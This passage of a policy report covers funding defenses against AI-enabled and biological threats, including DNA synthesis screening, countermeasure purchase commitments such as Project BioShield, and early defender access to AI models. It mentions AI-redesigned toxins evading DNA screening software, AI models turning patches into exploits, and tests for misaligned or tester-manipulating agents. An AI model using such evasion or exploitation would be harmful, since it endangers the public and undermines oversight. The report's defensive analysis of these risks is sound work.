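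A mandate on sellers would cover both. In early 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would direct the Commerce Department to require gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers. The European Commission proposed screening duties in its draft Biotech Act in December 2025. The UK's 2024 screening guidance is voluntary. Requiring every domestic seller to screen would also remove the price advantage that some now gain by not screening.

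The details of a mandate would matter because AI can help both attackers and defenders. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), a team led by Microsoft researchers, used AI to redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins so that the screening software used by DNA sellers might not recognize their genes. Some tools missed many of the redesigned versions. After updates, the tools caught an average of about 97% of the versions most likely to work. A law that named an approved version of the software could have left sellers using the weaker one. Requiring sellers to pass regular tests with new disguised sequences would be safer.

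Even perfect screening by each seller could miss a buyer who splits a DNA sequence into short pieces and orders them from several companies. Detecting this requires the sellers to compare orders, which they may resist because the orders reveal their customers' research. Laboratories can also make DNA on their own benchtop machines, so a rule would have to cover the machines' makers. Foreign sellers are even harder to regulate. A country could ban imports from companies that don't screen, but the ban would be hard to enforce because a tube of DNA fits in an ordinary envelope.

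## Buying medical countermeasures before they are needed

Screening DNA orders makes a biological attack less likely but can't rule one out, and new diseases also appear naturally. Governments therefore pay for medical countermeasures, which are vaccines, drugs, tests and devices for use in an epidemic or a biological, chemical or nuclear attack. The US has run a dedicated program for buying them since 2004, often against threats that have never materialized. This program is the closest precedent for buying AI defenses against attacks that nobody has yet carried out.

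### Paying for effort or for results

A grant pays for effort, so the developer keeps the money even if the product fails. An advance purchase commitment is a binding promise to buy a product at set terms if someone develops it, so it pays for results. A prize also pays for results, but the winner may not have to supply anything afterward. Economists call grants "push" funding and the other two "pull" funding.

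Suppose a vaccine costs $500 million to develop and has a 20% chance of working. There is a 10% chance of an outbreak that requires it, in which case the developer could sell $10 billion worth. The chance that the vaccine both works and is needed is 2%, so expected sales are $200 million and no firm develops it. If the vaccine would be worth $200 billion to society in an outbreak, its expected value is $4 billion, eight times the development cost.

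A government could close the gap by promising $2.5 billion for a working vaccine, whether or not an outbreak occurs. A firm would have a 20% chance of earning the money, so its expected revenue would be $500 million, just enough to cover its costs. This assumes the payment also covers any emergency doses. If the firm could sell those separately for $10 billion, a promise of $1.5 billion would be enough. Neither figure includes the cost of making the doses or the return investors would want for waiting several years.

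A $500 million grant would have the same expected cost to the government as the $2.5 billion purchase commitment. The choice between them depends largely on who knows the odds. Suppose five firms apply for the grant, and only the firms know that one has a 20% chance of success and the others 2% each. An official who picks at random funds a project with an average chance of less than 6%. Under the purchase commitment, each weak firm would have to spend $500 million for an expected $50 million in revenue, so it would stay out.

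The commitment's weakness is that the good firm has to raise the $500 million itself. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) therefore describes pull funding as a supplement to grants.

The promise also has to be binding. Suppose the vaccine works and producing it costs another $1 billion. The firm has already spent the $500 million on development, so it would rather accept any price above $1 billion than sell nothing, and a government that is the only buyer knows this. A firm that expects such a negotiation won't start development. Economists call this a hold-up problem. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) bases its formal model on this problem and finds that the best terms depend on how close the product is to the market.

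The commitment mainly has to get research started when a product is far from market, but for a vaccine in late trials it has to get the firm to build enough factory space. A simple subsidy per dose gives a sole supplier little reason to do so, because the firm will eventually collect the whole fund with a small factory and would only collect it sooner with a larger one. Kremer and colleagues would instead tie each firm's share of the fund to the capacity it promises.

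### Project BioShield and the VaxGen contract

Anthrax spores sent through the mail killed five Americans in 2001. Congress responded in 2004 with Project BioShield, a fund of about $5.6 billion over ten years to create a guaranteed market for countermeasures that had no commercial buyers. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) could sign a contract up to eight years before it expected a product to be licensed, but would pay only on delivery.

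The first contract went to VaxGen, a small California company that had never licensed a vaccine. In November 2004, HHS promised it $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine, with the first 25 million due within two years. In December 2006, HHS canceled the contract because VaxGen had failed to start a required clinical trial.

GAO's *Project Bioshield* (2007), an audit for Congress, found that an HHS official had put the chance of success at 80% to 90%, while a key VaxGen official had put it at 10% to 15%. At 15%, VaxGen's expected payment from the contract was about $130 million before costs. Payment by results is supposed to deter a firm that knows its odds are this poor, but it doesn't if the firm expects the buyer to renegotiate. VaxGen expected HHS to relax the deadlines, and in May 2006 HHS did extend them by two years.

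The government also changed what it was asking for. Seven months after the award, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on using unlicensed products in an emergency. Officials at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded VaxGen's earlier work, told GAO that the guidance described a product 85% to 90% of the way to a license, whereas they had assumed about 30%.

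*Renewing the Project BioShield Act* (Kadlec, 2013) reports that HHS paid VaxGen only $1.5 million under the contract. Payment on delivery therefore protected taxpayers but didn't get them a vaccine. GAO explained that BioShield had removed the risk of having no buyer for a successful product but left the developer with the risk of failure. A large drug company can spread that risk over many products, but VaxGen couldn't. In 2013, most large drug companies were still avoiding this market.

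In December 2006, Congress let HHS pay up to half of a contract's value as developers met milestones before delivery, and created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) to fund products that were not ready for a BioShield contract. Since then, BioShield has combined push and pull funding.

By early 2013, HHS had bought eight products through 11 contracts worth $2.7 billion. Kadlec, a former White House biodefense official with research funding from the biotechnology industry's trade group, judged that BioShield had achieved its aims. The Congressional Research Service report *The Project BioShield Act* (2014) was less positive, noting that the government still lacked countermeasures against many of the agents it considered most dangerous.

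The totals have since grown. ASPR's *Project Bioshield* lists 29 supported projects, 23 products in the national stockpile and 25 that the FDA has licensed or approved. ASPR, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, is the part of HHS that oversees BARDA.

Most of these products probably wouldn't exist without public money, because they have almost no other buyers. Cefiderocol, an antibiotic that hospitals already use against resistant infections, is an exception. BioShield bought $37 million of it, according to CIDRAP's *BARDA places first order for cefiderocol for resistant infections, biothreats*. The purchase added to the country's reserves but didn't have to create a market. It is harder to tell whether BioShield as a whole was worth its cost, because most of its products have never been used in the kind of attack they were meant for.

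### What it costs to keep a stockpile

Vaccines expire, so a government that wants a permanent reserve has to keep buying. While VaxGen was working on its vaccine, HHS bought 10 million doses of BioThrax, an older anthrax vaccine, as a stopgap. GAO calculated that doses costing $123 million would expire in 2008 and another $106 million worth in 2009. A customer who uses a product every day can keep an emergency reserve fresh at little extra cost. The armed forces were using large amounts of BioThrax, so GAO recommended a shared inventory that would supply the oldest doses to the troops first.

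The smallpox reserve had a similar problem. In 2007, HHS agreed to pay $500 million for 20 million doses of a vaccine that was safer for people with weak immune systems. The vaccine, now called Jynneos, proved useful without a smallpox attack when health officials used it against a 2022 outbreak of mpox, a related disease. By then, most of the original doses had expired. BARDA now supports a more stable, freeze-dried version.

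ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) estimates that US health agencies need $66.9 billion for countermeasures in fiscal years 2025 to 2029. This includes $1.4 billion for anthrax and $2.3 billion for smallpox. If funding stayed at the level proposed for 2026, the agencies would fall $33.5 billion short.

The $33.5 billion doesn't measure underinvestment as this report defines it, because the agencies estimated their needs without weighing them against other uses of the money or showing that each extra dollar would prevent a dollar of expected loss. Congress also gave BARDA's programs and the stockpile about $675 million more for 2026 than the proposal ASPR used to calculate the gap. If Congress kept exceeding the proposal by that much, the gap through 2029 would be about $2 billion smaller.

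The evidence of a shortfall is better for products that already work. BARDA pays for development and the first purchases, and the stockpile is then supposed to take over the buying. ASPR expects up to 13 products to make this transition by 2029, but warns that the stockpile's budget hasn't kept pace and that products without commercial buyers may be lost. Suppose the government has spent $300 million developing a drug, and the only factory needs $20 million a year in orders to stay open. Skipping a year's orders would save $20 million, but if the factory closed, the government could have to spend much of the $300 million again.

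### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

The best-known purchase commitment outside biodefense was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. It was killing more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries each year. In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to buy the vaccines for low-income countries. Donors would pay a premium for the first doses, and in return companies would keep supplying the vaccine for years at a lower price (Snyder, Begor and Berndt, 2011, *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines*).

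The contracts capped that price at $3.50 per dose for ten years. The projected need was 200 million doses a year, and each firm's share of the fund equaled the share of that need it promised to supply. GSK and Pfizer each initially promised 30 million doses a year, or 15% of the need, which entitled each to $225 million.

By 2018, nearly half of the children in the eligible countries were fully vaccinated, a higher rate than in the rest of the world. Kremer and colleagues report that the vaccines had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives.

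The dispute is over how much of this would have happened anyway. One pneumococcal vaccine was already on sale in rich countries, and versions suited to poorer countries were in late trials before the program began. The program therefore tested whether a commitment can expand supply, but it provides little evidence on whether one can get research started. Getting research started is the main problem with defenses against new threats.

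Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without the commitment. Their best evidence is a comparison with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi, the international body that ran the program, bought over a similar period without a commitment. Pneumococcal vaccine coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster than rotavirus vaccine coverage did. If it had grown at the rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine.

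A comparison of two vaccines can't rule out other explanations, such as production problems specific to one of them. The three economists also helped design the commitment. *Unjournal Evals*, a post that collects outside reviews of their paper, recommends further checks on how robust the estimates are.

Some activists also argue that donors overpaid. Both companies kept supplying the vaccine after the price fell to $2.90, which suggests that at least one would have joined for less than $3.50. Kremer and colleagues reply that the harm to children from a failed deal would have far outweighed donors' savings from a lower price. They calculate that offering $3.50 was better than offering $2 if the lower offer carried at least a 4% risk that the firms would refuse. That threshold depends on how well donors would have spent the savings.

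### Warp Speed, CEPI and the value of spare capacity

Operation Warp Speed, the US program for COVID-19 vaccines, funded both development and advance purchases in 2020. Moderna received about $1 billion for development and a separate order for 100 million doses. Pfizer took no US development money but had a $1.95 billion order that depended on the FDA authorizing its vaccine. The FDA authorized both vaccines in December, about seven months after the program began.

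Operation Warp Speed shows how well the government can buy a vaccine once everyone knows it is needed. In the earlier example, if demand were certain, expected sales would rise from $200 million to $2 billion, and a firm would develop the vaccine without help. Warp Speed probably helped mainly by saving time, because it paid companies to start manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked. A $500 million production line with a 20% chance of being useful is worth building early if the time saved would be worth more than $2.5 billion.

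In a pandemic, getting vaccines sooner can be worth far more than their price. A team that included Kremer estimated in 2021 that capacity for 3 billion courses of COVID-19 vaccine a year was worth more than $5,800 per course to the world, while governments were paying between $6 and $40. A manufacturer that earns $40 from a course has little reason to build an extra factory to deliver it three months sooner. Governments therefore have to pay for spare capacity separately, preferably before an outbreak, since a factory can take years to build.

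The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which governments and foundations launched in 2017, relies mainly on push funding. It helped pay for the first approved chikungunya vaccine, which US regulators licensed in 2023, though they suspended the license in 2025 over serious side effects. CEPI also funded an Oxford University team working on a vaccine for MERS, a coronavirus disease. The team hadn't finished the vaccine by 2020, but it adapted the design for COVID-19. A commitment to buy a MERS vaccine would have paid Oxford nothing for this work. Grants are therefore better suited to research that may turn out to be useful against a different threat.

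### Canceled projects and new money since 2025

In May 2025, HHS revoked a contract worth nearly $600 million with Moderna for a bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*. In August, HHS canceled or cut back 22 more projects worth nearly $500 million, including some proposals it hadn't yet funded. All involved mRNA vaccines, which cause the body's cells to make a piece of a virus so that the immune system learns to recognize it. HHS Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said the data showed that these vaccines "fail to protect effectively" against infections such as COVID-19 and flu. He promised to move the money to other technologies.

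Madad argued in *Why Defunding mRNA Vaccine Research Is a Catastrophic Mistake* that the decision put millions of lives at risk. Kennedy's reason for it is weak when applied to emergency vaccines. Protection against COVID-19 infection did fade within months, but the mRNA vaccines greatly reduced severe illness and death, and companies can design a new one within days of learning a virus's genetic sequence. Funding other types of vaccine as well is reasonable, in case mRNA fails against some future disease, but that doesn't require ending the mRNA projects.

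The cancellations may also make future promises more expensive. In the earlier example, a $2.5 billion commitment just covered the firm's costs. If the firm thinks there is a 20% chance that a later administration will cancel the deal, the government has to offer $3.1 billion for the same effect. Setting money aside in advance makes a promise more credible, but Congress can still redirect the money. From 2009 on, it moved about $1.8 billion of BioShield's original ten-year fund to other uses, mostly BARDA's development work. In 2019 it authorized $7.1 billion for BioShield over ten years, but ASPR notes that Congress hasn't appropriated that money.

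BioShield now depends on annual budgets, which have held up better than the mRNA projects. The following figures come from ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request*:

| Program | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA's development work | $1,015 million | $1,050 million | $654 million |
| Project BioShield | $825 million | $850 million | $725 million |
| Strategic National Stockpile | $980 million | $1,000 million | $938 million |

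The proposed cut to BARDA is smaller than it appears because about $105 million of it is salaries and expenses that would move to another budget line. The remaining cut is about $291 million, or 28%. The request also includes more money for making drug ingredients in the US.

Developers may gain another government customer. Under the Department of War and NIH's *Interagency Agreement*, NIH will transfer money to the Department of War, which will award contracts for countermeasures against pandemic flu, emerging diseases and weapons of mass destruction.

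In August 2026, BARDA expanded a competition for antiviral drugs to $150 million. The drugs are meant to work against whole families of viruses, including those that cause dengue and Zika. ASPR's *BARDA Announces SMART Antiviral Prize Concept Stage Winners* (2026) describes awards of $2.5 million to each of nine teams, followed by up to $52.5 million in milestone payments. Much of the prize money arrives long before anyone has a working drug, so it works partly as a grant. The winners will still need a buyer, because developing a drug can cost more than $1 billion.

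Prizes can also pay for AI itself. In September the Department of Homeland Security opened a competition for AI that detects and identifies biological threats (Camden 2026, *DHS S&T Opens AI Prize Challenge for Biodetection*). Detection suits a prize because judges can test each entry on samples whose contents they know.

AI could also reduce the need for purchase commitments by making countermeasures cheaper to develop or more likely to work. If it raised the chance of success in the earlier example from 20% to 50%, expected emergency sales would reach $500 million and a firm could break even without a commitment. The firm could also break even if AI instead cut the development cost to $200 million. AI is less able to reduce the cost of clinical trials, which are a large part of the total.

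A government that had already made the $2.5 billion promise could then overpay. At a 50% chance of success, it would expect to pay $1.25 billion for work that costs $500 million. Commitments should therefore be short or include a price review when AI is changing development costs quickly.

### Which AI defenses could a government buy this way?

Software is easier to supply than a vaccine because a government can copy it for every user instead of ordering 75 million doses. But it is harder to keep software effective and to specify what it must do, whereas a vaccine contract can specify a dose, a laboratory test and a delivery date.

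Because hackers adapt, a detector that stops 95% of attacks when it is delivered might stop only 60% a year later. A $10 million contract could therefore pay $4 million at acceptance and $2 million after each of three later tests. An independent laboratory would need to choose new attacks for each test and keep them secret, or the seller could build a product that passes the tests but fails against real attackers.

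The buyer and seller also have to agree at the start on what counts as passing. Confusion over this damaged the VaxGen contract, even though vaccine regulators had decades of experience. A promise to buy "protection against AI attacks" would be much vaguer, so a seller could reasonably expect a dispute over payment.

Formally verified code is the best fit, because a computer can check that it meets its specification and new attack techniques don't invalidate a correct proof. Human reviewers would still have to decide whether the specification covers everything that matters, because the proof doesn't rule out dangers that the specification leaves out.

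A verified library can pass every check and still go unused, for example because it runs too slowly. Kremer and colleagues address a similar problem with vaccines that are still far from being developed. They suggest that recipient countries pay part of the price to show that they want the product. Free software has no price, so the government could instead tie part of its payment to how many systems adopt the library.

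Suppose developing the library costs $4 million and has a 50% chance of success. An $8 million payment on success would cover the cost on average. If the government instead pays $3 million for a verified library and makes a second payment only if enough users adopt it, the developer takes on more risk. With a 60% chance of adoption, the second payment would have to be about $8.3 million. The government's expected cost is still $4 million, but it pays only $3 million, rather than $8 million, for a library that too few people use.

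A government could reserve computing capacity for emergencies, much as it might reserve a spare vaccine factory. It could pay cloud companies for the right to use their chips within hours of a major attack, so that defenders could scan code and test patches even if commercial demand was high. Other customers could use the chips in the meantime. Suppose 10,000 chips rent for $2 an hour each, or $1.50 to customers who accept that they may lose access in an emergency. Paying the 50-cent difference would cost the government about $44 million a year, compared with $175 million to rent the chips and leave them unused.

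Capacity alone wouldn't have solved the PHP emergency, because the developers were short of experts. A government could keep experts on retainer too. Paying 100 engineers $50,000 each to be available at a day's notice would cost $5 million a year, plus their wages when called in. The hard part would be recruiting engineers whose employers could spare them during a crisis.

| Defense | What would trigger payment | Main weakness |
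|---|---|---|
| Verified code library | A computer accepts the proof and reviewers approve the specification, with a further payment on adoption | The specification may omit a danger |
| Reserved computing capacity | The provider makes the chips available in unannounced drills | Chips become outdated, and experts may still be scarce |
| Repair engineers on retainer | The engineers respond on time in drills | Their employers may need them in the same emergency |
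| Detector for misaligned AI agents | It catches a set share of hidden test cases with few false alarms, and passes again later | Real agents may behave differently from the test cases |
| Updates to DNA screening software | It flags newly disguised sequences that the seller hasn't seen | Passing doesn't make DNA makers install it |

Grants are better when nobody can write the test yet, as with much of the research on detecting misaligned AI. Ongoing work such as monitoring a utility's network needs a regular service contract, because there is no finished product to deliver.

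A purchase commitment can also waste money on products that companies would have developed anyway. AI companies are already building better tools for finding software flaws because businesses will pay for them, so a government would gain little by promising to buy one. It would gain more by promising to buy a verified replacement for an old software library that thousands of companies use but none will pay to rewrite.

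Kremer and colleagues suggest offering several commitments, each smaller than the pneumococcal one. For AI defense, ten contracts of $10 million would cost at most $100 million, about 7% of the pneumococcal fund. The government could then see which tests sellers had gamed before promising larger sums.

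## Putting defense first in how AI is used and released

Grants, subsidies and purchase commitments change how much society spends on defense. Other proposals would let defenders use new AI capabilities before attackers have them. A patch protects a hospital far better if it is installed before attackers can find the flaw than if it is installed afterward.

### Differential technology development and d/acc

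The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the principle in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In a passage quoted by *Differential technology development*, an online introduction to the idea, he argues that a technology's effects depend on who develops it, when and in what context. Funders can influence these factors by turning "funding spigots on or off", so he recommends paying attention to how fast different technologies develop relative to one another.

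In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues applied the principle to government research funding, regulation and philanthropy. They suggest delaying or halting some technologies that increase a risk, and speeding up defensive, safety and substitute technologies that reduce it. In software, a system that catches intruders is defensive, a method for keeping an AI agent within its instructions is a safety technology, and a programming language that prevents memory errors is a substitute for one that allows them. The approach requires someone to foresee what a technology will do and to speed up or delay its arrival. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible.

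Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, added a political condition with "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, which favors defenses that don't give more power to a central authority. He worries that the authority in charge of a centralized defense could itself become the danger. He proposed d/acc in 2023 and updated it in *d/acc* (2025). His examples include open-source vaccines, air filtering and formally verified software.

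Market incentives alone wouldn't lead companies to follow either recommendation, because a company's sales don't reflect the harm its technology lets others do. Suppose a security company can afford to develop only one of two tools. The first, which finds security flaws, would earn the company $10 million and save its users $80 million, but attackers who got hold of it would do an extra $60 million of damage. The second, which installs patches automatically, would earn $6 million, save its users $50 million and be useless to attackers. The second tool is worth $30 million more to society, but the company builds the first because it earns more.

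Buterin's condition makes the funding problem harder, because there is often no way to charge for a defense that has no central point of control. He wants public-goods funding that doesn't depend on a few officials' judgment. He helped develop quadratic funding, which distributes money according to public support, but critics found that it became a popularity contest and neglected little-known software that other projects depend on. Under his newer proposal, jurors would judge which of two projects contributed more to a third, and competing AI models would extend those judgments to many more projects. This could direct money to maintainers few users have heard of, though someone would still have to provide it.

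Buterin found the objection from AI safety researchers most compelling. They argued that if extremely capable AI may arrive within a few years, there is too little time to build all these defenses, and governments also have to slow the dangerous work. In response, he supports liability rules, including liability for the owners of equipment that an AI system hijacks to cause a catastrophe. If those rules proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved their use every week. He regards both measures as temporary.

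### How much a head start is worth

Suppose defenders get a new AI model on January 1 and attackers get an equally good one on April 1. Either model can find a flaw in software that a hospital uses. Developers need two months to write and test a patch, and the hospital needs another four to install it. The hospital fixes the flaw at the end of June, so attackers have three months to use it. If both sides had received their models on April 1, attackers would have had six months.

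Halving the time a hospital is exposed, from six months to three, may achieve very little if attacks are frequent. If attackers take two weeks on average to reach an exposed hospital, the chance that they reach it within three months is still over 99%. Halving the exposure helps more if attacks are rare. If attackers take a year on average, the chance of an attack falls from 39% to 22%. Cheap AI attacks make frequent attacks more likely for systems that anyone can reach over the internet.

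The time an organization stays exposed depends on the lead and on how quickly it can complete the repair:

| Time to write and install a patch | No lead | Three-month lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1 month exposed | None | None |
| Six months | 6 months | 3 months | None |
| Twelve months | 12 months | 9 months | 6 months |

A short head start for defenders fully protects a cloud provider that can patch in a month, but a water utility that takes a year to patch is still exposed for most of that year.

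The table leaves out what attackers can learn from the patch itself. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time needed to turn a patch into a working attack has fallen from days or weeks to hours. In the example, the patch comes out at the end of February, and attackers can study it with an older model. The hospital is then exposed from March through June, four months instead of three. A longer lead wouldn't help, because the hospital is now exposed for as long as installation takes. Faster installation would help, and so would temporary protections like those that Cloudflare and others prepared before the PHP patches.

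In reality, nobody knows in advance when attackers will catch up. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models the dates as random. A head start succeeds if a selected defender deploys its protection before attackers obtain a substitute for the model and before the developer releases it to everyone. Let *μ* be the rate at which defenders finish, *λ* the rate at which sophisticated attackers find a substitute, and *τ* the length of the window in years. The chance of success is then

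*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − *e*^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)).

Commey's illustrative value for *λ* is 0.95, which means attackers need a little over a year on average. If defenders need six months on average, *μ* is 2 and a three-month window succeeds 35% of the time, because some defenders finish much faster than average. Doubling the window raises the chance to 52%. Halving the defenders' average time instead raises it to 57%, without further delaying the public release.

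Estimates of the US lead vary. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (August 2026), Fist, Khan and colleagues put Chinese and open-weight models about eight months behind the best American ones. They expected Chinese organizations to be able to deploy a model as capable as Mythos Preview widely by the end of the year, which gave the US about four months to prepare. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt cite estimates that China lags by three to seven months. They also note that within weeks of Anthropic's Mythos announcement, OpenAI released a model with nearly the same scores on cybersecurity tests. A company that restricts access to its model therefore gains little time unless its competitors do the same.

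### Giving defenders a model before its general release

At present, the developer usually decides who gets a model early. *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, by the US think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes differential access as promoting adoption by defenders while limiting access to the most dangerous capabilities. In May 2025, IAPS researchers proposed a "rapid response force" of organizations whose software many others depend on. They suggested Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, all of which later joined Anthropic's Project Glasswing (Ee and Kraprayoon, *Beyond Glasswing*, 2026).

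OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) opposes confining advanced models to "a very small number of approved partners", arguing that criminals already have useful tools and will soon have better ones. It proposes "controlled acceleration", with several levels of access. Users of more powerful or permissive models would face stricter vetting and monitoring and make stronger security commitments. Small hospitals and utilities that can't run such models themselves would get help through security companies and government-supported programs. OpenAI gains customers from wider access, but its case for reaching small utilities before attackers catch up doesn't depend on that commercial interest.

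The main cost to the developer is the profit it loses by delaying general release. In Commey's model, a private developer subtracts from its profit only the share of the harm it expects to bear. Suppose a three-month delay would cost it $400 million and prevent $1 billion of harm. If lawsuits and lost business would make the developer bear 10% of that harm, waiting would save it only $100 million, so it would release immediately. It would wait only if it bore more than 40% of the harm.

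Landolt and colleagues reach a more hopeful result. In their model, a developer sets the release dates, and then a defender and an attacker race to patch or exploit flaws. The developer does best by giving the defender early access. But the developer's payoff includes the defender's welfare, so the result fits a regulator, or a developer that cares about outsiders, better than a developer that cares only about profit. They also base their estimates of AI capabilities on the judgments of a panel of language models.

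A government could require or negotiate early access. The June executive order that led to Gold Eagle also called for a 30-day review of new frontier models before release. CSIS supports the review and wants reviewers to look for dangerous capabilities and for misaligned behavior, such as manipulating the people who test the model. The review gives defenders a head start only if they can use the model during those 30 days, and even then 30 days is short compared with a six-month repair.

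Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt propose that the White House negotiate agreements guaranteeing federal agencies, contractors and infrastructure operators access to current and future models. Officials could choose recipients using intelligence that developers don't have. They could also scan software written specifically for the government, which Glasswing doesn't cover. The agreements should include cheaper models, because Mythos costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller ones. A utility that can afford to check its systems with Mythos once a year could run a smaller model about twice a month for the same money. The smaller model would miss some flaws, but the more frequent checks could catch new ones much sooner.

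Outsiders can easily check when a developer released a model to the public, but they have more difficulty checking who used it before then and for what. OpenAI proposes identity checks, signed legal statements and monitoring, and would reduce or remove access if it detected abuse. An independent auditor could compare the usage records with the list of approved users. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt warn that the arrangement depends on security at the developer, its contractors and every partner, since a thief who copied the model from any of them could end defenders' head start.

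Even good records of early access don't show whether defenders used the time well. Ee and Kraprayoon want a government-backed program modeled on Operation Warp Speed to choose the most important defenders, turn AI models into tools they can run, and send engineers to install them. National laboratories could test the tools on digital copies of a utility's control systems before utilities used them on the real ones. Security companies have little incentive to do this work for a small group of customers with very different equipment. ARPA-H, a US health research agency, is already spending more than $40 million on automated tools for finding and patching security flaws in hospital systems. A government that pays for early access could ask how many serious flaws the recipients had fixed, and how many users had installed the fixes, by the general release.

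### Reserving AI labor and computing power

A developer with a capable model can run many copies of it at once. A rule could reserve some of their labor, or the chips they run on, for defensive work such as checking code and writing patches.

Fist and colleagues propose that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, draw up guidelines with thresholds for unacceptable risk from AI systems that automate AI research. If a system crossed a threshold, the government and companies would consider moving researchers and computing power from that research toward safety, wider use of existing AI and society's ability to withstand attacks. Fist and colleagues don't think the evidence justifies this shift yet, but they want a plan for making it while keeping the companies commercially viable. They also support Operation Patchlight, a proposed three-year national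 effort that would give infrastructure defenders AI security tools and free computing power.

Forethought, a research group in Oxford, has made a broader case for directing AI toward protective uses. In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that people can speed up particular beneficial applications, for example by gathering the data they need. These applications include tools that improve judgment and help people cooperate, as well as defenses against specific threats.

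The cost of a reserve depends on how much defensive work a developer already does. Suppose its chips could earn $10 billion a year. Setting aside 5% of them would cost up to $500 million in lost revenue. But if 4% already do security work for the developer or its paying customers, the developer can satisfy the rule by adding 1%, which would cost $100 million. Regulators would need to measure existing work first, and the developer would have an incentive to relabel ordinary debugging as defense.

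A reserve that applied to only one company would help its competitors, and a national rule could help foreign ones. Governments would therefore want to verify how companies in other countries used their chips. Fist and colleagues describe several possible methods, including rerunning a small sample of a data center's work and using power meters to infer the kind of work it is doing. None of these methods is mature, and by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide are developing them.

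Such methods might show that a company had used the required computing power to analyze code, but they would be less able to show whether the company meant to repair the flaws it found or exploit them. An auditor could instead check a random sample of the resulting patches to see whether they fixed serious flaws and whether maintainers had accepted them. Counting patches alone would reward companies for fixing trivial bugs.

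Extra AI labor also can't speed up every part of a repair. Even if reserved AI agents finished the hospital's patch in a day, installing it would still take about four months. So part of the reserve should go to listing the hospital's machines, testing updates on copies of them, and planning how to install the updates without interrupting care.

### Choosing research that helps defenders more

Research funders and AI developers can also choose which capabilities to improve. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 ways AI could affect cyber conflict and finds no single answer to whether it will favor attack or defense, so funders have to judge each project separately. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest automated patching, inventories of an organization's machines, and tools that connect related security alerts. Developers could train models on data from these tasks.

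Research on reliability may also favor defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that defenders in critical sectors struggle to adopt AI tools because there is no standard way to assure the tools' quality, while attackers face no such constraint. A hospital can't use an automatic patching tool that breaks one machine in ten, but a criminal can profit from a tool that fails nine times in ten, so a good test of reliability is much more useful to the hospital.

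The choice of research is especially important in biology. Fist and colleagues argue that would-be attackers mainly lack information and practical know-how, which AI can supply, while defenders are limited more by factories and other physical infrastructure. They acknowledge that, as of mid-2025, researchers had not found a significant effect of AI on novices' ability to create biological weapons, but they want to begin now because defenses take time to build. They recommend reserves of respirators and trials of air-cleaning technologies such as far-UVC light, which can kill airborne germs. Respirators and air cleaners give attackers almost no help. They also recommend spending $80 million a year on a federal early-warning system that looks for unfamiliar pathogens.

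This approach usually costs a developer less than delaying a release, because the developer still has a product to sell. The developer gives up only the difference in profit between the defensive project and the one it would otherwise have chosen. In the earlier example of the two security tools, that difference is $4 million, so a small grant could change the company's choice and produce an extra $30 million of benefit.

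A funder could check the result by testing a model on matched attack and defense tasks. If further training raises the share of known flaws the model can patch from 40% to 70%, and the share it can exploit from 30% to 35%, the training probably favors defense. The case for that conclusion is much weaker if the share it can exploit rises to 65%. The funder can't judge from the percentages alone, because one successful attack may do more damage than several patches prevent.

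### When defensive tools help attackers

Many of the best defensive tools are hard to separate from weapons. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want federal agencies to use AI systems to break into their own networks and find weaknesses. An attacker could use the same systems against those networks. An agency has some advantages over an attacker, since it can give the system its own source code and run tests openly, but it also has to fix the weaknesses the system finds.

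In Landolt and colleagues' model, giving the same improved AI to both sides doesn't help the defender and can make it worse off. The defender benefits from having better AI than the attacker, however good the AI is. The model assumes that defense takes more steps than attack, so it fits shared software whose users are slow to install patches better than a cloud service whose owner can patch every server itself.

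Products that give the user only a result, like those Anthropic introduced in August, reduce the danger but work best for tasks with a useful defensive output, such as a patch. A security researcher who has to produce a working attack to prove that a flaw is serious would still need fuller access.

### Who controls early access?

Whoever chooses who gets early access has power over everyone else's security. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) warns that price, infrastructure or another state's export decision could cut a country's defenders off from the best models while its adversaries used comparable ones. Commey adds that a developer that hosts a model may see users' sensitive data, and that controlled access can exclude users through price or eligibility rules. Restrictions imposed under an urgent security program could also remain long after the reason for them had gone.

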